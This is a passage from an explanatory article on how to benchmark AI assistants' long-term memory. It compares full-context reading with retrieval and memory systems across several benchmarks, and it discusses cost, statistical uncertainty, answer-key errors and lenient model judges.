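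At 256 tokens per passage, the answering model reads at most 3,840 tokens. At GPT-5-mini's prices, this costs about 0.2 cents per question, including the answer but not the reranker. Raw-history retrieval would then cost less than full context from the first question, even with a valid cache. The break-even point near ten questions therefore applies to memory systems that rewrite the history, and is a poor guide to the cost of searching the original text.

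### Histories longer than the window

Beyond a certain length, the history no longer fits in the model's context window, so cost is no longer the deciding factor. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) tested such lengths with BEAM, the benchmark whose shortest level was used in the comparison of six memory systems. Its 100 invented conversations range from 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each follows one user through a planned storyline, and the researchers linked ten such plans to make the longest conversations. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of required points.

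Plain search returned the five exchanges closest to the question. No model in the test could read 10 million tokens, so "full context" at that length means the most recent part that fits. Llama 4 Scout, the only available model with a large enough window, needed too much computing power to include.

| Average score, 0 to 1 | 1 million tokens, full context | 1 million, search | 10 million, latest part only | 10 million, search |
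|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.259 | 0.307 | 0.104 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.199 | 0.271 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.191 | 0.302 | 0.109 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.193 | 0.285 | 0.133 | 0.211 |

Every model did better with search at both lengths. Qwen2.5-32B had a window of only 128,000 tokens, so it could not have read even the million-token conversations in full. The other three could, and they still scored low. Length clearly doesn't fully explain their low scores, because they also scored only about 0.24 at 100,000 tokens, close to the 24.4 out of 100 that Zhou and colleagues got at that length with another model.

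At a million tokens, Llama 4 Maverick did better with search than with full context only because of one of the ten kinds of question, those that the conversation does not answer. It scored 0.742 on these with search and 0.221 with full context. Its average score on the other nine kinds was about the same with both methods. Gemini and GPT-4.1 nano did better with search even when those questions were excluded.

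For summaries, reading everything had a clear advantage at around 128,000 tokens but not at a million. At a million tokens, only Llama 4 Maverick summarised better from the full text (0.207) than from five retrieved exchanges (0.145). The other three models did worse with full context, which suggests they could not make good use of that much text. No score from either method exceeded 0.21. The researchers' own system, LIGHT, which adds running notes on the whole conversation to the search, scored between 0.22 and 0.32.

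These are small or older models, and the scoring is also in doubt. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, audited the scoring on 1,100 BEAM questions and could not settle whether the answers were correct. They also varied how many passages the model received and found that each additional token brought a smaller gain.

A second way to handle a history that doesn't fit is to let the model open parts of it on demand. *Pull* (2026) puts a directory of the conversation in the prompt, and the model chooses what to expand. On 263 questions at the million-token level, GLM-5 scored 0.464 this way with about 65,000 tokens per question, compared with 0.299 when given the latest 163,000 tokens. The plain searches in the same experiment scored below 0.14. That contradicts the results of Tavakoli and colleagues, so those searches may have been badly set up.

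Mnemon keeps the original records and has a small, fast model judge the results of several searches, up to fixed limits. Its cost per question rose by only 11 percent as the history grew from 100,000 to 10 million tokens.

### Searching a longer history

If the cost per question stays the same as the history grows, the model reads a smaller share of the history. In *MemStrata*, a limit of 24,000 tokens covered about 22 percent of an average LongMemEval-S history but only 1.6 percent of one in LongMemEval-M. LongMemEval-M has the same questions, but its histories are about 1.5 million tokens long. The relevant entries therefore have to rank above many more irrelevant ones to fit within the limit.

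Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how many entries a search must return to include all the evidence. They hid sentences in text from books, for example one that says Stuart has been vegan for years, and treated each line as an entry. A one-step question asks who cannot eat fish. A two-step question asks who cannot eat brandade, so the search has to connect the name of a fish dish with a remark about being vegan. The table shows k, the smallest number of returned entries that included all the evidence for every question.

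| Length of the text | Entries | k for one-step questions | k for two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 characters | 66 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 characters | 584 | 10 | 92 |
| 1 million characters | 5,730 | 96 | 890 |

A million characters is roughly 250,000 tokens, a little more than Tomasz has stored. For two-step questions, the number of entries the search had to retrieve to miss nothing (k) stayed at 15 or 16 percent of the total at each of these lengths. If the search must not miss anything, the amount of text the model reads therefore grows with the history, as it does with full context. These figures are for the worst case, because the hardest of a handful of questions determined k for all of them.

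Better ranking reduces the problem a good deal. On one of the three books, a reranker lowered k at a million characters from 104 to 1 for one-step questions and from 920 to 149 for two-step ones. Keyword search needed more entries than embeddings for both types of question.

Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, can lower the score. On MemoryAgentBench, Bao and colleagues got nearly the same score with 5 to 60 passages, but scored 14.6 points lower with 120 than with 15. In a collection of 609 news articles, Banerjee and colleagues found that the top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82 percent of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19 percent.

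*BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from conversations. It used 325 medical questions about histories of 2 to 238 sessions, sorted into five groups by history length. A-Mem perfectly answered about 95 percent of the questions in the shortest group and 74 percent in the longest. Full context scored high in every group and averaged 90.5 percent overall, 10 points above A-Mem and 39 above plain search.

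Longer histories may come with harder questions, since different people's histories contain different things to ask about. To check this, the researchers gave each of 100 questions a short, a medium and a long history by removing irrelevant sessions from before the evidence. The median lengths were 23,000, 36,000 and 48,000 tokens. As the history grew, A-Mem's score rose slightly, from 78.3 to 83.0, and LightMem's stayed between 73 and 75. Irrelevant text alone therefore did not visibly lower either system's score at these lengths, which are less than a quarter of the length of Tomasz's history.

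## What a test score says about the model

Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 22.2 percent of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly when Zhou and colleagues gave it the full history, and 78.0 percent when a search picked ten turns for it. The model, questions and histories were the same in both runs. The score therefore depends on both the model and how it is given the history, and one run with one method can badly understate what the model can do.

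The method can also hide the difference between two models. Bao and colleagues used MEME, a test with 1,188 questions about facts that change over time. In some questions, one event alters other facts that depend on it. For example, if Tomasz moves to another city, he no longer uses his old gym, though no entry about the gym records that. The researchers tried full context, raw-history retrieval and an oracle condition in which the model received only the evidence, in date order.

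| Percent correct on MEME | Full context | Raw-history retrieval | Only the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, average of all six kinds of question | 29.3 | 39.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average of all six kinds | 63.2 | 43.2 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, knock-on changes | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, knock-on changes | 48.2 | 3.7 | 82.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores only four points higher than GPT-4o-mini with retrieval, but 34 points higher with full context. A company that had chosen retrieval because it suited GPT-4o-mini, then switched to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and kept retrieval, would have gained four points and missed another 20 available with full context.

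With retrieval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini look equally incapable of following knock-on changes. When given only the relevant text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash can follow them, while GPT-4o-mini almost never does. A search for Tomasz's gym returns entries about the gym and probably misses the one about his move, so the retrieval score is a poor measure of either model's reasoning.

### What a model can do and what a product will do

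Testers who want to know the best a model can achieve with a user's history should try several methods, including full context and a good search, and report the best result. Those who want to know how a particular assistant will behave should test it as it is, with its own memory, search settings, instructions and model. Another set-up might score higher, but the assistant's users don't benefit from methods it doesn't use.

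Reporting the best of several methods introduces a bias of its own. Suppose ten methods would all get 70 percent right in the long run, and a tester runs each on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}}\approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, which is seven points. The real bias is smaller because the methods answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. The remedy is to choose the method on one set of questions and measure it on another.

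Yang and colleagues adapted their counting system, TallyMem, to histories of software projects. They developed the adaptation on 25 projects and ran it once on 99 others, where it scored 13.8 points higher than the version without the counting program. For their tests with agents' logs, they had developed the system on half of the logs. On the other half, the gain with Qwen3.6-27B was 0.1 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.7 to 1.0.

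Scores for the same model and approach can differ between tests. Yang and colleagues got 65.0 percent from Qwen3-32B with full context on AMA-Bench, the general set of questions about agents' logs. Earlier published scores for the same model and approach, from tests with different prompts and limits on the text, were between 51 and 52 percent. Yang and colleagues also ran one of their own methods on two installations of Qwen3-32B that stored the model's weights at different precision. Accuracy on 688 questions was 64.2 percent on one and 62.2 percent on the other, but the verdicts matched on only 86 percent of the questions.

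### The mix of questions

An overall score is an average over kinds of question, so it also depends on how many of each kind the test contains. The scores for single facts and summaries in *OmniMemBench* make this easy to calculate. Simple RAG scored 0.980 on single facts and 0.205 on summaries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with full context scored 0.816 and 0.642. If a test contains only these two kinds and a share *s* of the questions ask for single facts, the averages are

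$$\text{RAG}=0.980\,s+0.205\,(1-s)\qquad\quad \text{full context}=0.816\,s+0.642\,(1-s)$$

RAG comes out ahead when its advantage on single facts outweighs its disadvantage on summaries:

$$0.164\,s>0.437\,(1-s)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s>\frac{0.437}{0.601}\approx 0.73$$

RAG ranks first only if more than about 73 percent of the questions ask for single facts. At 80 percent it leads 0.825 to 0.781, and at 50 percent it trails 0.593 to 0.729.

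Gemini 3 Flash wrote the RAG answers, so it is fairer to compare them with Flash given the full context. Flash with full context scored 0.784 on single facts and 0.560 on summaries, which lowers the share of single-fact questions at which RAG breaks even to 64 percent. If two thirds of a user's questions ask for single facts, RAG beats Flash with full context but loses to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of RAG's lead on single facts may also come from the written captions it received in place of pictures and recordings. Without that lead, full context would win for any mix of questions.

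The researchers set the mix of questions by quota, capping single-fact questions at 10 percent of each person's candidates and most other kinds at 15 percent. They then removed faulty questions, which left 2,719, including 315 single-fact questions and 307 summaries. The overall lead of 0.750 to 0.594 for Gemini 3.1 Pro partly reflects those quotas. LongMemEval's very different mix, which has no summaries, favours search.

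Neither mix is an estimate of what people ask their assistants. A developer who has a log of real requests can weight the score for each kind of question by its share of the log. Without a log, the separate scores are more useful than the average. A product that could reliably tell questions about single facts from requests for summaries could use the better method for each. With equal numbers of the two, it would average 0.811, higher than either method alone.

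### Reference conditions

A tester cannot tell from a single score whether the search, the length of the text or the model's reasoning caused the errors. Running the same model on the same questions under several conditions can narrow down the cause.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No history | The question alone | General knowledge, guessing and safe generic answers |
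| Full context | The whole history | Finding and using evidence in a long text, without search errors |
| Strong raw-history retrieval | Passages from a well-built search of the original text | What a simple search can supply, as a standard for memory systems |
| Oracle evidence | Exactly the entries that contain the answer | Reasoning from the evidence, without search errors or distracting text |
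| Oracle summary | A short statement of what the evidence implies | Applying a conclusion that the model did not have to draw itself |

Models can score surprisingly high without any history, so a score alone doesn't show how much a memory system helped. On AMA-Bench, Qwen3-32B got 21.9 percent right from the questions alone and 24.3 percent with Mem0, so the memory system added only 2.4 points. In the advice tests of Yu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's answers suited the user in 41 percent of event-aligned requests without any of the user's history.

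Withholding information from a model can even raise its score. *OmniMemBench* includes questions that the history cannot answer, where the right response is to decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.552 on them with the full history and 0.870 when the researchers removed all the pictures, recordings and videos. Keeping only the latest 32,000 tokens of each history produced a score of 0.958 on these questions and 0.078 on questions about single facts. A model that knows almost nothing about the user often declines to answer, so it scores well on these questions. Testers should report scores on these questions separately.

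The retrieval condition has to be strong because a weak search makes any system compared with it look better. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier papers and found that several had compared memory systems with searches that used overlong passages, returned too few of them or lacked a reranker. Such flaws can change which system scores higher. On MemoryAgentBench, Bao and colleagues' raw-history search scored 48.3 with GPT-4o-mini, and the best memory system scored 43.8. The search dropped to 44.4 without its reranker and to 36.6 when it returned a single passage.

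On MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 85.5 out of 100 with only the evidence. The missing 14.5 points are errors that the model made with the right text in front of it, or errors in the grading. Its score was 22 points lower with the full history, which is roughly the effect of having to find the evidence in a longer text. It was 42 points lower with retrieval than with only the evidence, mostly because the search missed things.

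An oracle score isn't a strict upper limit, however. On Yu and colleagues' event-aligned requests, GPT-5-mini's alignment was 84 percent when it was given exactly the right chats and 90 percent when a search chose them. Annotators mark the entries they think an answer needs, but other entries may also help. An oracle summary can instead make the score too high, because it can contain most of the expected answer, as in these advice tests, where the judge apparently had the same summary.

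### Where the evidence gets lost

Yu and colleagues also measured the loss inside three memory systems, stage by stage. They estimated the share of the evidence that survived in storage, the share of the stored evidence that the search returned, and the share of the returned evidence that appeared in the answer. Multiplying the three gives the share that got all the way through:

$$\text{share reaching the answer}=\text{stored}\times\text{retrieved}\times\text{used}$$

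The table gives the results for trajectory-corrective requests, where the user's plan goes against the way they have been changing.

| System (percent) | Stored | Retrieved, of what was stored | Used, of what was retrieved | Reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99.1 | 48.9 | 63.3 | 31 |
| Mem0 | 77.5 | 20.1 | 81.2 | 13 |
| SimpleMem | 58.1 | 31.0 | 72.5 | 13 |

A-Mem keeps the original text of the conversations, so it lost almost nothing in storage. It lost half of the evidence in the search and a third of the rest when the model wrote its answer. Perfect storage would have added less than half a percentage point to its score of 31 percent, but a perfect search would have doubled it to 63 percent.

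Mem0 lost nearly a quarter of the evidence when it rewrote the chats, and its search lost far more. Even if Mem0 had stored everything, only 16 percent would have reached the answer at the same retrieval rate. Its advantage was in the last stage, where the model used 81 percent of the short facts that Mem0 returned, compared with 63 percent of A-Mem's notes and 51 to 56 percent of what plain searches of the original chats returned. Condensed text seems easier for a model to use in an answer, which is consistent with the gains from the oracle summary.

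These figures are estimates, because a small model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each piece of evidence was present at each stage, and because multiplying averages is exact only if they are all taken over the same pieces of evidence. The differences between the systems are large enough to remain even if the figures are well off.

The final scores hardly reflected these differences. GPT-5-mini's answers challenged the user's plan 36 percent of the time with A-Mem and 34 percent with Mem0, although more than twice as much evidence got through A-Mem. On the requests where users mix up past events, about 53 percent of the evidence reached the answer with A-Mem, yet only 8 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers corrected the mistake. A model can mention the right events and still accept the user's version of them. Improving an assistant requires both measurements, since better search would not fix that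 last failure.

### How many questions are enough

Zhou and colleagues' best search over the original text answered 80.0 percent of the LongMemEval preference questions correctly, and the best memory system 76.7 percent. There are only 30 such questions, so the scores are 24 and 23 correct answers. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a plausible range for the long-run accuracy behind a score of *p* on *n* questions. With *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

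$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

A score of 24 out of 30 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 90 percent. A method that answers two thirds of such questions correctly in the long run could get this score, and so could one that answers nearly nine in ten. Narrowing the range to five points either way would take about 250 questions.

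A score of 78 percent on the full set of 500 questions has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 78 percent from 22, but many published leads are narrower. Bao and colleagues report that their search method ranks first on LongMemEval with 87.53 percent, ahead of the memory system Memora with 87.40. The difference of 0.13 points amounts to less than one question in 500.

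Questions about the same person's history are not independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger. If one conversation happens to be confusing, a method will probably miss several questions about it. For *n* questions spread evenly over conversations with *m* questions each, a common approximation of the number of independent questions they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

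where *ρ* measures how much answers about the same conversation resemble one another, from 0 to 1. Bao and colleagues used the 1,540 LoCoMo questions that have an answer, which concern just ten conversations, or about 154 each. Even a slight resemblance of 0.05 would make them worth only about 180 independent questions. Yang and colleagues allowed for this in their counting test by resampling whole logs instead of single questions when they calculated their intervals. The 2024 me.bot pilot is the extreme case, because no number of questions about one person can show how much people differ.

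### Invented users

Most of the histories in these tests are synthetic, and the model that writes them can affect the ranking. In the part of *OmniMemBench* that GPT-5.5 rebuilt, full context still beat RAG, but the two Gemini models swapped ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Gemini 3 Flash by 0.750 to 0.698 on the original questions, while Flash led by 0.570 to 0.528 on the new ones. The second gap is small enough that it could be due to chance, so the test seems to rank methods more reliably than it ranks similar models.

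Yu and colleagues defend synthetic histories because they can control how the user changes and know where the evidence is. Oracle conditions and measurements by stage depend on knowing where the evidence is. They accept that invented conversations may lack the ambiguity and variety of real ones. Their test also allows only one reply per request, while a real assistant could ask Tomasz about allergies before planning his week in Thailand. This limit probably makes the models look worse than they would be in use.

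### When the history fits in the window

Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, also criticised LongMemEval-S, whose histories of about 115,000 tokens fit in most current context windows. They argue that it tests how well a model uses its context window, and that a proper memory test must be longer than the window. They cite results from Mastra, which develops a memory system. With GPT-4o, Mastra's system scored 84.2 percent, compared with 60.2 percent when the model was given the full history. Penfield Labs argue that this was largely because the system compressed the text to fit more comfortably in the window.

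The criticism is fair when someone cites a LongMemEval-S score as evidence that a memory system can handle ten years of notes. It is weaker as an objection to the test itself. Full-context scores on the test range from 22 to 89 percent, so fitting the text into the window doesn't guarantee a right answer. An assistant with a few months of history also faces the same task. *OmniMemBench* takes a broader view of memory than Penfield Labs, treating search, memory systems and full context as alternative ways of making a history available. It notes that its scores measure the whole process, not memory alone.

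A test measures different things as context windows grow. A 128,000-token model in 2024 had barely enough room for a LongMemEval-S history, so its score partly measured how close it was to its limit. A model with a million-token window has plenty of room, so its score measures how well it reads the history. The longer version, LongMemEval-M, still exceeds such windows, so the developer has to select or compress the history.

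### Wrong answer keys and lenient judges

Penfield Labs checked the answer key of LoCoMo, a benchmark behind many memory systems' published claims, and found errors that affect the score in 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4 percent). One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", with a picture captioned as a red sports car. The car's name came from a stock-photo search query that assistants never receive. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives Sunday's date. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong person.

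Because the LoCoMo answer key contains errors, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6 percent under a strict judge. Bao and colleagues report 93.7 percent on the same number of questions for their search with GPT-4.1-mini. A score above 93.6 percent implies that some answers matched errors in the key or that the judge accepted answers that differed from it. A half-point lead near the top of the LoCoMo rankings therefore doesn't show a developer which system is better.

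The judge is the larger problem. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and graded the answers with GPT-4o-mini, using the set-up from published evaluations. The judge caught about 89 percent of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.8 percent of vague answers that were on topic and missed every detail.

This leniency can distort a comparison of methods. Suppose two methods each get 40 percent of the questions right. If all the errors of the first are specific, the judge wrongly accepts 11 percent of them, and the method scores

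$$0.40+0.60\times0.11\approx0.47$$

If all the errors of the second are vague, it scores

$$0.40+0.60\times0.628\approx0.78$$

Real methods make more than one kind of error, so actual distortions will be smaller. But when a search finds the right conversation and misses the relevant sentence, the answer tends to be vague. If Tomasz asks who repaired the boiler and the assistant replies that a heating engineer came in January, the judge might well mark that answer correct.

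Yang and colleagues found far fewer judging errors in their counting test, where the right answers are numbers, names or lists that a program can check. They compared the judge's verdicts with a program's on 3,870 answers and read the 47 on which the two disagreed. In 36 of them, the judge had accepted a wrong answer, typically a count that was one or two short. The program was wrong in the other 11. Correcting the verdicts lowered the score of full context from 49.3 to 47.0 percent and left TallyMem at 93.8. The judge's mistakes had therefore favoured full context, but the ranking stayed the same. This check would have missed any errors that the judge and the program shared.

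The scores in that test are more reliable than those on AMA-Bench, where people and models wrote the reference answers. The judge there rejected 42 TallyMem answers that turned out to be right, 29 because the reference was wrong and 13 because the judge misread a correct reference.

Changing the judge can also shift the scores for only one kind of question. For *OmniMemBench*, two people outside the research team independently graded 650 answers and gave identical marks to 92.6 percent of them. The chosen judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with the human marks on 91.8 percent, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. Kimi-K2.5 agreed on 83.4 percent, and its errors were concentrated in questions with a false premise. People gave those answers an average of 0.910, GLM-5.2 gave 0.915 and Kimi-K2.5 gave 0.580. GLM-5.2 was too strict on questions about facts that changed over time, giving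 an average of 0.287 compared with 0.408 from people, so the published scores on those questions are probably somewhat low.

Sometimes the judge's instructions are at fault. Zhou and colleagues found that the published grading set-up for BEAM did not show the judge the question, so they put it back. They also had to specify that "the conversation doesn't mention this" counts as an answer when the conversation doesn't answer the question. Scores from the original set-up are not comparable with theirs, even for the same model and method.

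### What a model's developer reports

Developers publish their own long-context results when they release a model. Anthropic covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in a joint system card, a document on the models' abilities and risks, from June 2026. According to the website Agentpedia, the card's long-context results are mostly for Mythos 5 and include GraphWalks, a test that fills the prompt with a list of links between points. The model has to name the points it can reach from a given start in a set number of steps, or the points that link directly to a given point. The score, F1, combines the share of named points that are correct with the share of correct points that the model named.

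| GraphWalks (F1, out of 100) | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Points within reach, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Points within reach, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |
| Direct links to a point, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 |

These are full-context scores and do not measure search. They are useful evidence about distraction, because a prompt full of similar links is a hard test of it, and Mythos 5 still handled a million tokens well. The drop of nearly 12 points on the multi-step questions shows that longer prompts still reduce accuracy. However, every link is explicit and the question names the starting point, so the task is closer to asking where the man who replaced Tomasz's pump lives than to choosing a novel for Tomasz.

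Anthropic reports in its release announcement that Fable 5 stays on task over millions of tokens and gets better results by using its own notes. The newsletter Natural20 describes one of the tests behind this claim, in which the model played the card game Slay the Spire. Keeping notes in files improved its play three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. The model wrote those notes itself and knew which game they were for, whereas a memory system that reads Tomasz's entry about the peanut biscuit has to decide what to keep before anyone has mentioned Thailand.
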